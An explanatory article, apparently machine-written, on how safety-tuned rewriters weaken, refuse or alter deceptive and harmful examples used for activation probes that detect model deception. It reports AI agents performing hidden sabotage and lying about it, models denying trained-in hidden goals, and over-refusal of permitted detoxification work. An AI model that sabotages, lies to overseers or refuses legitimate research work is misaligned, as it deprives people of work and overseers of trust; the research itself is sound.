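# When safety-tuned language models rewrite harmful or deceptive text for activation research

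## Why researchers ask a language model to reword their examples

Activation research studies the numbers a language model computes while it processes a text, as well as the text it writes. Much of this work concerns safety. Researchers look inside a model for signs that it is deceiving a user or is about to produce something harmful, so they need example texts in which somebody deceives or does harm. They also need each example in several wordings, to check that the signs they find are related to the deception or harm and not to the phrasing. Researchers often ask a second language model, the rewriter, to supply those wordings.

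Most language models used for rewriting have been trained to avoid harmful output. When asked to reword a lie, such a model may refuse, add a warning, or return fluent text in which the lie is weaker or missing. "Sanitization" refers to all three. A researcher who doesn't notice it ends up measuring something other than the intended concept.

### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) examines small open models including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each of these activations is a point in a 4,096-dimensional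 space. Researchers in the field work on the assumption that texts with a given concept lie, on average, to one side of texts without it.

To find out which side, researchers use contrastive pairs, which are two texts meant to differ in only one concept. Some of the simplest come from *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), which pairs "a chef is happy" with "a chef is sad" and fills the same template with a hundred different subjects. Pairs about dishonesty take more writing. For example, suppose a seller knows that nobody has ever inspected the roof of the house. In one text the seller tells a buyer that the roof passed inspection, and in the other the seller admits that it never had one.

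The researcher runs both halves of every pair through the model under study, records the activations at a chosen layer, and averages each half separately. The activation direction is the difference between the two averages:

d = m₊ − m₋

Here m₊ is the mean activation of the texts with the concept, and m₋ is the mean activation of the texts without it. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes this "difference of means" as a widely used technique. It subtracts one mean from the other and needs no training.

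A probe is a classifier that takes activations as input. It gives a new text with activation x the score s = d · x by projecting x onto the direction d, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the deceptive texts averaged (3, 1) and the honest ones (1, 1). The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). A new text at (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. The deceptive average scores 6 and the honest average 2, so with a cut-off halfway between them, at 4, the probe labels the new text deceptive. Other probes learn their direction by logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, but they also score by projection.

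Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

Researchers can also use the same direction to steer a model, which means changing its behavior by adding the direction to its activations while it generates text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several ways to compute a direction, from subtracting the activations of a single pair to averaging over many. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scale each direction so that adding one unit moves the average honest activation exactly onto the average deceptive one. Steering with their difference-of-means direction shifted the model's yes-or-no answer on whether a transcript was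 deceptive, but on new scenarios it hardly changed how deceptive the model's own replies were.

### When a direction follows the wording

Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two halves of a pair have in common and keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones. Suppose the deceptive texts in the toy example are also more formal, and formality raises the second number, so that the averages become (3, 3) and (1, 1). The direction is then (2, 2) and the halfway cut-off is 8. A very formal honest text at (1, 4) scores 10 and is wrongly flagged as deceptive, while a casual lie at (3, 0) scores 6 and goes undetected.

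This happens with real data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), a study of image generation, describes an age direction computed from prompts that paired young women with old men. Moving an image along that direction changed the person's gender as well as their age.

Careful researchers design their pairs to keep such leaks out. In the deception pairs of Bajwa and Poesio, which follow an earlier design, both halves contain the same unfinished true sentence, for instance about the reclassification of Pluto. The halves differ only in the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which describes the assistant as honest in one half and deceptive in the other. The probe reads only the unfinished sentence, 7 of the 56 tokens in the Pluto example, because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would reveal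 the label. On held-out pairs of the same design, three of their five probes ranked every deceptive example above every honest one. On role-play scenarios in which the assistant's answer contained the lie, the best of the five reached an AUROC of 0.706. Model size may partly explain the lower score, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had scored 0.964 on those scenarios.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using test sets that set truth against something that usually accompanies it. In one set, each prompt gives a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answers are in round brackets and so break the instruction, while the wrong answers follow it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier truth and deception probes ranked the wrong answers as more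 truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, because they had been tracking obedience. A new probe ranked this set perfectly, which is unsurprising because it was trained partly on examples in which the instructions required a false answer. Its AUROC of 0.976 on role-played falsehoods, which it had not seen in training, is stronger evidence.

False alarms support the same conclusion. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested published deception probes on honest material that only looks deceptive: sarcasm, a translator rendering a deceptive line, and an actor rehearsing one. The probes often flagged this material as deceptive. An actor reading the roof seller's part says the same words as the seller without deceiving anyone.

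### The rewriting test

To check whether a direction is following the wording rather than the concept, a researcher can take texts with known labels, make a surface edit to each (a change of wording, order or register that is meant to preserve the concept), and score the new versions with the original direction. If the scores stay about the same, that is evidence that the direction tracks the concept. It is harder than it sounds to specify what must stay the same for the concept to count as preserved.

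Results of such tests differ widely. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models, an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on incorrect answers. Linear probes distinguished the activations of the two versions almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. On paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, the AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59. The results were similar whether the paraphrases were made by swapping words, restructuring sentences or translating into another language and back.

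Mishra and colleagues found a much smaller loss. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write every pairing in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual internet post. A probe trained on the textbook style averaged 0.775 on unseen facts in that style and scored about 0.10 lower on the other three. The plain difference-of-means version dropped by about 0.08. Because a model's rewrites carry its own stylistic patterns, they repeated the test on 100 facts with Gemini 3 Flash and found a similar loss.

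*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an even better score, 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions, but the test was easy because the rewording only put phrases such as "Simply put" in front of an unchanged answer.

A probe's score can fall on reworded examples for several reasons. The probe's direction may have followed the wording instead of the concept. The model under study may also separate the concept less clearly when the text is strange. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, where they altered true and false statements with typos, inverted word order and translation, and trained fresh probes on each altered set. Even the fresh probes got worse as the text grew less like ordinary training data, so the problem was that the activations separated true from false less clearly, not that an old direction failed to carry over. Finally, the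 rewriter may have removed the concept from the text. If a rewrite no longer contains a lie, the probe is right to give it a low score, but the researcher will record this as a failure.

Researchers also use rewrites to build the pairs from which a direction is computed. If every lie appears in a dozen phrasings, no single phrasing can dominate the average. Mishra and colleagues saw some benefit from this. Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered about 0.06 of AUROC on the three non-textbook styles but slightly lowered it on textbook prose. Some researchers have a language model write the pairs from scratch. For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception such as bluffing, forgery and white lies.

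The two uses risk different errors. When rewrites only test a direction found on other data, a bad rewrite can make the test result wrong but doesn't change the direction. When rewrites supply the pairs used to compute the direction, any change the rewriter made to the concept enters the averages and affects every later measurement made with that direction. The size of this effect can be worked out arithmetically, and depends on whether the concept was weakened or changed into another.

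### Why a language model does the rewording

People sometimes reword a few dozen examples by hand, but larger sets are impractical. The 4,000 variants in the medical study cost about $20 to generate with a language model, or half a cent each. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid roughly $60 to have a model rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results. Their method, *RATE*, measures what influences the scores that reward models give to answers during training.

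Software that follows fixed rules is even cheaper, but its output reads oddly. One transformation that Haller and colleagues used inverts clauses so that they sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. A language model can turn a textbook question about the most frequent "etiology" of right-sided heart failure into "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol", which someone might actually type. Fluency matters because strange text can lower a probe's score for reasons unrelated to the concept.

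Language models also make changes that nobody asked for. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos when asked to change a different feature of a review. They therefore rewrite each text twice, first changing the feature and then changing it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that side effects common to both cancel out. This method assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo correction fits that assumption well enough, but a rewriter that tones down deceptive texts and leaves honest ones alone would violate it.

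### What safety tuning can do to a rewrite

Such a rewriter is easy to find because of how developers train their models. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a very large collection that includes deceitful and cruel passages. Safety tuning then teaches the model to decline or moderate harmful output. Von Klinski and colleagues describe post-training as teaching a helpful, harmless and honest assistant persona while leaving the model able to simulate other personas. A request to reword a lie for a research dataset is harmless, but it looks much like a request for help with lying.

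For the roof seller, the outcomes could run as follows.

| Outcome | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The seller knew that nobody had ever inspected the roof. "It passed inspection," he told the buyer. |
| Faithful rewrite | "That roof? Passed its inspection," the seller assured the buyer, knowing full well that no inspector had ever looked at it. |
| Refusal | I can't help with rewriting a passage in which a seller deceives a home buyer. |
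| Partial refusal (added disclaimer) | The faithful rewrite, followed by: "Please note that sellers should always be truthful about a property's condition." |
| Softening | "It should be fine on inspection," the seller told the buyer, though he had not checked the records. |
| Substitution | The seller knew that nobody had ever inspected the roof. "Buy it or stop wasting my time," he told the buyer. |

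The softened version replaces an outright lie with a careless guess. The seller in the substituted version is hostile but tells the buyer nothing false.

A refusal is easy to spot because it doesn't mention the seller or the roof, and a researcher who skims the file or searches it for apologies will find it and can discard it. An added disclaimer is nearly as visible. A softened rewrite is harder to detect because it keeps the same people and house and rewords the example in good English, as the researcher asked, but leaves out the lie.

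Mishra and colleagues had a similar problem with text that was incorrect but not harmful. Unless the prompt includes an example of a wrong answer kept wrong, the rewriter "silently repairs" the medical error, and the label no longer fits the text. Even with the example, two language models used as judges disagreed about how many wrong answers had been preserved. At the same threshold, one flagged 120 of 300 rewrites and the other flagged one. This hardly mattered in that study, since dropping the flagged rewrites changed the average loss by at most 0.0023. The corrections may also result more from training for accuracy than from training against harm.

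Checking rewrites by hand doesn't guarantee that they keep the original intent. For *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 371 role-play scenarios about deception to look less like tests, then checked every rewrite by hand for a change of intent. In the example they print, the original character is an employee who wants to spread false rumors about a colleague. The rewritten character wants to "subtly reinforce negative perceptions" of her work, which a person can do by repeating a true complaint. One example doesn't show how many of the 371 scenarios changed in this way, or whether safety tuning was the cause. After the rewriting, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop to models behaving differently when a prompt no longer resembles a test, but removing some of the falsehood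 from the scenarios would also have reduced deceptive answers.

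## What a rewrite must keep for the concept to survive

Whether a rewrite is faithful depends on the concept being studied, so the researcher has to write down what that concept requires before judging any rewrite against it. Harmfulness, dishonesty and misaligned intent have different requirements, and a rewrite can preserve one while losing another. For example, a rewrite in which an employee undermines a colleague without saying anything untrue is still an example of workplace malice, but not of lying.

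### Harmfulness

A rewrite of a harmful text must keep its target, the kind of harm and the severity. For example, a landlord might tell a friend that he will cut off the heating in January until the old woman on the second floor moves out. A rewriter can freely change the register and word order. But if "the old woman on the second floor" becomes "people", the threat no longer has a particular target. If the landlord raises her rent instead, the kind of harm is different. If he turns the heating down a little, the harm is the same kind but much less severe. All these versions still describe an unpleasant landlord, so a quick read can miss the change.

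Other texts are harmful because of what they help people do. Instructions for breaking into a house are useful to a burglar if they contain enough working detail, whatever their tone. A rewrite that keeps every heading but replaces the decisive step with "use a suitable tool" keeps the subject but removes the harm. A threat, by contrast, can lose most of its practical detail and still be a threat.

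Whether a rewrite must keep a slur depends on the rest of the sentence and on the concept being studied. Replacing a slur with the neutral name for the same group looks like a surface edit, since both words refer to the same people. A sentence demanding that the whole group be thrown out of the country is still hostile after the replacement, because the slur mainly added intensity. But if the sentence only reports that two members of the group have moved in next door, the slur is the only hostile thing in it, and the rewrite must keep it. If the researcher is studying abusive language as such, the rewrite must always keep slurs.

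Some evidence suggests that measured toxicity need not depend on slurs. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), many replies arguing against hate speech scored as highly toxic. Deleting quoted passages from the replies and replacing common slurs with "person" did not change the overall pattern. However, few of the replies contained slurs to begin with, so the result may not hold for texts full of them.

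### Dishonesty

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. A rewrite of a lie must therefore keep a statement, the speaker's belief that it is false, and an aim to mislead.

A rewrite of a lie must preserve the mismatch between what the speaker says and what the speaker believes. The statement itself can be true. In the encyclopedia's example, from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied. Someone who says something false by honest mistake has not lied.

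A narrator can simply state what a character believes. With a language model it is harder to establish. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, needed a rule for labeling the 163,016 transcripts in their FIBS dataset, on which they trained deception probes. They avoid defining deception, which usually involves intent, and label "knowing falsehoods" instead. Call the model M, its final reply r, and everything before that reply the context C. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood if r asserts at least one statement s such that

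Bel_M(¬s | C)

which means that the model, given the context, believes s to be false. Any one of three grounds is enough to attribute a belief to the model:

1. Contextual evidence. The context contains clear evidence for the belief, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
2. Neutral elicitation. The context contains some pressure or incentive that the researchers expect, given the model's training, to make it deny the fact. When they remove that pressure and change as little else as possible, the model states the fact with high probability.
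3. Training-instilled belief. The model predicts a body of training text well, and could not do so without having absorbed the fact.

Anyone can check the first ground by reading the transcript. The training examples rely on that ground, or on facts so well known that any competent model has learned them. The other cases require knowledge of the particular model. For example, a model that denies having a secret goal is lying only if it has one, and a reader can't tell whether it does from the denial alone.

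The definition is about a model's own reply, but it also applies to the roof story if the seller takes the place of the model. The contextual evidence is then the sentence "The seller knew that nobody had ever inspected the roof." If a rewriter cuts this sentence as unnecessary background, the seller's claim is still there, but nothing in the story shows that it is a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude statements that are true but misleading, and they do not require deceptive intent. Leaving out intent has support in philosophy. Marsili reports in *Lying and Certainty* that most authors now regard an intention to deceive as common in lying but not necessary. Leaving it out does broaden the category, because a model can knowingly state a falsehood without trying to mislead anyone, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception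 Detector for AIs*. Excluding misleading truths matters more for rewriting, because a rewriter can turn a lie into a misleading truth.

### Rewrites that change the type of deception

Suppose the buyer asks whether the roof has passed inspection. The seller can mislead the buyer in several ways. The labels below come from the sixteen types of deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

| The seller's answer | Type | Knowing falsehood? |
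|---|---|---|
| "It passed inspection." | Overt lie | Yes |
| "It passed. The surveyor's report is at my office." (There is no report.) | Counterfeit | Yes |
| "No inspector has ever found a fault in it." | Partial truth | No |
| "The boiler passed in March." (It did.) | Trick | No |
| "Have you seen the garden yet?" | Evasion | No |

Every answer is meant to keep the buyer from learning about the roof. A researcher studying deception in general could accept any of the others as a rewrite of the first, but the last three would no longer count as examples under the FIBS definition.

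Probes respond differently to these types of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares probes trained on Gemma 2 9B, each with an instruction describing one type. Across ten test datasets, the best of these probes for each dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.689 for a probe trained with a general instruction to be honest or deceptive. Choosing the best probe after seeing the results inflates that gain. In a fairer check, the probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

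The probes' scores also fell into clusters. Scores for overt lies, partial truths and concealment tended to rise and fall together. Another cluster included trick, evasion, white lies and forgery, while the counterfeit probe's scores didn't cluster with any others. These groupings don't match the distinction between false and misleading statements, so a researcher can't predict from the definitions whether a probe will still work after a rewrite changes the type of deception. On artificial test sets, one for each type, the matching probe ranked among the top three in only eight of sixteen cases, so the probes seem to share much of their signal.

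Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that the type of deception can be harder to recognize than deception itself. Luikham studied fabrication and omission in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, both when a prompt instructed the model to deceive and when the scenario only gave it an incentive to. Probes trained on instructed deception could still separate honest from deceptive replies in the incentive scenarios, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.893. Probes that also had to name the type of deception identified only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions correctly. The study tested only one model, and another language model supplied the labels for the incentive scenarios.

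When a rewriter turns a fabrication into an omission, the result may be something the model under study represents differently. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, gives falsification, concealment and equivocation separate probe targets. A dataset about deception in general can mix types, but its maker should know which types the original texts contained and which the rewrites contain.

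### Misaligned intent

Misaligned intent requires a principal, the person or organization the speaker acts for, and a speaker whose goal conflicts with the principal's. The roof seller has no such goal, because he acts for himself and owes the buyer no service. If he were the buyer's agent and secretly took a commission from the owner, the same false sentence would be both a lie and a sign of misaligned intent. A rewriter tidying the prose could make him the owner's agent, which would remove that conflict but leave the lie unchanged. Adding that the buyer had approved the commission would also remove much of the conflict.

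The speaker must hold the goal, not just describe it. An article about how corrupt agents cheat their clients describes many misaligned goals, but its writer doesn't hold them. Role-play is a less clear case. Smith and colleagues study strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and they doubt that role-play reliably produces it. In one of their examples, a test prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's posture and gaze as well as his false assurance, much as a novelist would. It isn't clear that a model in this position intends to deceive anybody.

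Dataset makers should decide whose intent the texts are about. When the model under study reads a passage about a corrupt agent, the intent is the character's, and a rewrite can preserve it by keeping the character's goal and the conflict with the client. Faithful rewriting can't show whether an activation direction found from such passages also detects the model's own goals.

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect misaligned actions through false statements. They gave AI agents a hidden side task that the user had not requested. After each action they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared a falsehood probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". Silent sabotage makes "No" false, which the probe can detect. In transcripts like these, the concept depends on the limits of the user's request, so a rewriter who adds the side task to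 the request turns the sabotage into ordinary work.

### Weaker lies, quoted words and labels

A lie can become weaker and still be a lie. Concept intensity is how strongly a text expresses a concept, on some stated scale. For lying, *Gradual Lies* (2026) proposes the degree to which the speaker asserts something minus the degree to which the speaker believes it. Marsili uses 0.75 to illustrate the confidence that "probably" expresses and 0.5 for "perhaps" or "maybe", though only their order matters. If a flat statement counts as 1, and the seller's belief is 0 because he is certain that the roof never passed, then "It passed inspection" scores 1, "It probably passed inspection" 0.75 and "Perhaps it passed inspection" 0.5.

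Subtraction alone makes these three lies of decreasing strength. Marsili disagrees about the last one, arguing that "perhaps" weakens the speaker's commitment so much that the sentence is a supposition rather than an assertion, and that an insincere supposition is misleading but not a lie. On this account, changing "passed" to "probably passed" lowers the lie's intensity, but using "perhaps" removes the lie.

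A rewriter can also weaken the speaker's disbelief. In the softened version of the roof story, the seller says the roof "should be fine" without having checked the records. Marsili counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. The careless seller lacks that confidence, so he is no longer lying. A label of "lie" or "no lie" would reflect this change, but not the difference between "passed" and "probably passed".

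A text can also contain harmful words without using them to do harm. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) distinguishes using a word from mentioning it: "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while a remark that "Bananas" has seven letters only mentions it. People who argue against hate speech often quote it, and automatic classifiers may then flag them as hateful. A rewrite could similarly put the roof seller's words in an agency handbook: "Never write 'it passed inspection' unless you have seen the certificate." The handbook quotes the claim without making it. A rewriter that moves a threat or a slur into this kind of warning removes the harm, even though the words remain.

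The opposite can happen when a rewriter condenses the story to "The seller lied to the buyer about the roof." This reports the lie but omits the seller's belief and his false claim, both of which the original gives without calling him a liar. By the FIBS definition, the condensed version contains no knowing falsehood, because its only assertion is the narrator's, which is true. Averaging over condensed versions could produce a direction that follows the word "lied", the kind of leak that Bajwa and Poesio designed their pairs to avoid. Even a version that keeps the whole lie but replaces "he told the buyer" with "he lied" adds a label that the original didn't have.

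### The argument from similarity

Measuring how similar the rewrite is to the original is not a substitute for these criteria. Inferring from semantic closeness that the concept has survived requires assuming that close texts have the same meaning.

Closeness to the original text is easy to measure, and most rewrites will be close. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researcher computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. But texts that contradict each other can also be close. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compares several sentences with "Global warming is real" using a strong embedding model. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. If these were rewrites, a researcher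 who chose the closer of these two would keep the one that contradicts the original.

The step from closeness to sameness of meaning fails on a larger scale too. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, for instance replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). On average the original and edited sentences had a token overlap of 0.93, but the edits changed what the law required. Baral then calculated how much of its own range each similarity measure used to register the change:

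margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

One version of BERTScore, a common embedding-based measure, gave an average score of 1.000 for a sentence paired with itself, 0.982 for a sentence paired with its edited version and 0.193 for a sentence paired with an unrelated one. Its margin is 0.018 / 0.807, or about 0.022, so reversing the law lowered the score only about 2% as much as substituting an unrelated sentence. All seven embedding-based measures had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. Exchanging the insurer and the insured was especially hard to detect, with an average margin of 0.035 across the 13 scoring methods Baral tested, although there were only 14 such edits. In a harmful text, the corresponding change would exchange attacker and victim.

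An entailment test, which checks whether each sentence logically follows from the other, did much better, with a margin of 0.670. Baral didn't test harmless paraphrases for comparison, so the entailment test may also penalize faithful rewrites. The missing comparison doesn't change the finding about the embedding measures, whose scores barely moved in response to changes they should have detected.

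The same weakness applies to the roof story. If the seller's line becomes "Perhaps it passed inspection", the story gains one word and keeps all 17 of its original words. By Marsili's account the line is no longer a lie, although the seller is still misleading the buyer. A better embedding model might not help. Truong and colleagues retrained theirs to recognize contradictions, and the score for the "hoax" sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39. But their training examples treat a hedged sentence as a match for the plain one, pairing "I will probably go to school" with "I will go to school", so the model learns to place hedged versions close to the originals.

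Some philosophers would object that "perhaps it passed" is still a lie, because it asserts a possibility that the seller knows isn't real. Changing "knew" to "forgot" instead avoids this dispute. If the seller forgot that nobody had ever inspected the roof, his claim is an honest mistake, and 16 of the 17 words are unchanged.

Two texts can have the same meaning without both containing the concept. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having the same hidden goal, which only one had been trained to have. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but one denial was true and the other was a lie. A probe on the activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, which no comparison of the wording could have done. The roof story doesn't have this problem, because the narrator states what the seller knows. A rewrite that preserved the meaning of the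 whole passage would preserve the lie, but a high similarity score can't establish that a rewrite has preserved that meaning.

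## Refusals and added disclaimers

Refusals are easy to find and delete, but deleting them can still distort a dataset because models refuse to rewrite some kinds of text much more often than others. The most detailed measurements come from detoxification, which means rewriting an abusive text in neutral language while keeping its meaning. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on this task and examined which texts they refused.

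### Full and partial refusal

Im and colleagues write M for the model and x for its input, which consists of an instruction and the text to rewrite. The output is y = M(x). Three functions, each with the value 0 or 1, describe a request and its result:

- g(x) = 1 if the instruction itself is inadmissible, for instance because it asks for help with inciting harm. A legitimate instruction has g(x) = 0, however toxic the text that comes with it.
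- r(y) = 1 if the output is a refusal.
- s(y) = 1 if the output contains unnecessary safety warnings or moral comment.

An output y is a full refusal if r(y) = 1. A full refusal is also a false refusal if g(x) = 0. An output is a partial refusal if r(y) = 0 and s(y) = 1, meaning that the model rewrote the text and then commented on it, as in the version of the roof story that ends with a reminder to sellers.

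Im and colleagues count partial refusals as refusals, so each rate they report is the share of outputs with r = 1 or s = 1. This suits a study of excessive caution, but someone making a dataset would want the two rates separately. A full refusal contains no usable text, whereas a partial refusal contains a complete rewrite plus a sentence or two that don't belong. If those sentences stay in, they can add a difference between the two halves of a contrastive pair and so affect the activation direction. The function g matters less for making a dataset, because the rewrite is missing whether or not the model was right to decline.

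### How often models refuse to clean up hate speech

Im and colleagues gave each model a one-sentence instruction to detoxify the text while preserving its original meaning. They used default settings and no system prompt. The English texts came from three existing collections, Davidson, HateXplain and ParaDetox, which together contain about 47,000 toxic texts. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and seven open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

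Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%. On Davidson they ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B to 16.9% for Mistral, and on ParaDetox from 3.7% for Mixtral to 20.1% for Gemma 3 27B. HateXplain produced the highest rates, including 26.4% for Mistral and 32.5% for Mixtral. Mixtral refused less than any other model on ParaDetox but more than any other on HateXplain, so a trial run on one dataset may not predict refusal rates on another. Im and colleagues suggest that HateXplain draws more refusals because its texts mention social groups more often.

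All these refusals were responses to a request to make a text less harmful. A researcher who needs the text to stay harmful is making a request closer to those that safety tuning teaches models to decline, so refusal rates could well be higher. The study didn't measure refusals for that kind of request.

Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, classified which outputs were refusals. To check its accuracy, Im and colleagues had two people label 200 outputs, half of which Phi-4 had flagged. The annotators agreed with each other on 94.5% of the outputs, and Phi-4 agreed with their consensus on 87%. The lowest refusal rates are therefore uncertain, because a few wrongly flagged outputs in every hundred could produce a rate of 3%, though not one of 32%.

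### Which texts the models refused

The refused texts were generally more toxic than the collections they came from. Im and colleagues scored toxicity from 0 to 1 with a separate classifier. Davidson averaged 0.8405 overall, and the refused texts averaged higher for eight of the nine models. Mistral's refused texts averaged 0.8394. On ParaDetox, two models refused texts that were slightly less toxic than average. On HateXplain, the refused texts were much more toxic than average.

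Swear words seem to trigger refusals less than toxic meaning does, as Im and colleagues conclude. Only about 20% of the refused texts from HateXplain, where refusals were most common, contained a swear word, which supports their conclusion. The figures for Davidson (about half) and ParaDetox (about 60%) are harder to interpret, because 60% would be a strong effect if only 30% of all texts in the collection contained a swear word, and no effect if 60% did. The length and grammatical complexity of a text made little consistent difference.

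The group that a text was about made a larger difference. Phi-4 sorted the texts into categories such as religion, age and body type, and Im and colleagues then computed an over-representation ratio for each category c:

R_c = (share of c among refused texts) / (share of c among all texts)

A ratio of 1 means that the category makes up the same share of the refusals as of the data. The table gives the average ratio over the nine models, with the lowest and highest for any single model.

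| Category | Average ratio | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 | 1.22 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.94 (Mistral) |
| Religion | 1.49 | 1.15 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.81 (Mistral) |
| Political ideology | 1.36 | 1.11 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.52 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 | 0.73 (Mixtral) | 0.90 (Qwen3 30B) |

All nine models refused texts about nationality, religion and politics disproportionately often. The ratio for texts about sexual orientation varied between models, and was 1.43 for GPT-4o mini and 0.70 for Mixtral. A second model may therefore rewrite some of the texts that the first one refuses, but probably not those about nationality, religion or politics.

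Im and colleagues describe these ratios as bias. The ratios alone don't show whether the models react to the mention of a nationality or whether the texts about nationalities are nastier. A developer who wants to fix the behavior needs to know which it is, but a dataset maker is missing the texts either way.

Five of the models were also tested on French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean texts. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused as few as 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Political ideology was the most over-represented category in every language except German, where it was race and ethnicity. Each language had its own dataset, so the differences may come from the texts as much as from the languages. Im and colleagues think the low Chinese rates probably mean that the models fail to detect abuse in Chinese, not that they handle the task better.

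### What is left after dropping the refusals

The obvious way to deal with refusals is to delete them and carry on with the rewrites that remain. This changes the makeup of the dataset. The over-representation ratio can also be read as a category's own refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate. If the rewriter refuses a fraction ρ of all texts, it refuses a fraction ρR of a category with ratio R. A category that began with a share P of the data then has this share of the survivors:

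P′ = P × (1 − ρR) / (1 − ρ)

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 hostile texts, of which 100 (10%) are about nationality, and the rewriter refuses 200 (20%). With the ratio of 1.63, it refuses 32.6% of the nationality texts, or about 33 of them. About 67 are left among 800 survivors, so their share has fallen from 10% to about 8.4%. (The example puts each text in a single category. Phi-4 could assign several, so the published ratios strictly count labels.)

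The size of the effect depends heavily on the overall refusal rate. At a 3% refusal rate, the share of nationality texts would fall only to 9.8%, which hardly matters. At 40%, it would fall to 5.8%, and the dataset would lose almost two thirds of its nationality texts.

Refusals shift severity in the same way. Suppose that half of the 1,000 texts are mild and half severe, and that the rewriter refuses 10% of the mild ones and 30% of the severe ones. It again refuses 200, but severe texts now make up 350 of the remaining 800, or about 44%. The rewritten set as a whole is therefore milder than the original, even if each rewrite is faithful.

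A researcher could try to correct the proportions by giving each remaining nationality text a weight of about 1.19 instead of 1. This works if the remaining texts resemble the refused texts in the same category. The toxicity scores make that doubtful, because the remaining texts are likely to be less toxic.

A rewriter will probably refuse the harmful halves of contrastive pairs more often than the harmless halves. If the researcher deletes only the refused texts, the harmful halves no longer have the same mix of subjects as the harmless ones. The two averages then differ in subject as well as in harm, and the activation direction includes both differences. Deleting the whole pair whenever either half fails keeps the subjects matched, but it can't restore the severe examples, so the direction will reflect only the kinds of harm that the rewriter produced.

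### Telling the model that the request is for research

*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* (2025) describes a small experiment in which explaining the purpose of the rewrites increased refusals in two of four models. The models were asked to paraphrase 100 items from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They had to turn each request, together with its context, into a safe version of the same length and technical level. Each model did this three times, and the experiment compared the models' behavior with and without the phrase "for AI safety research".

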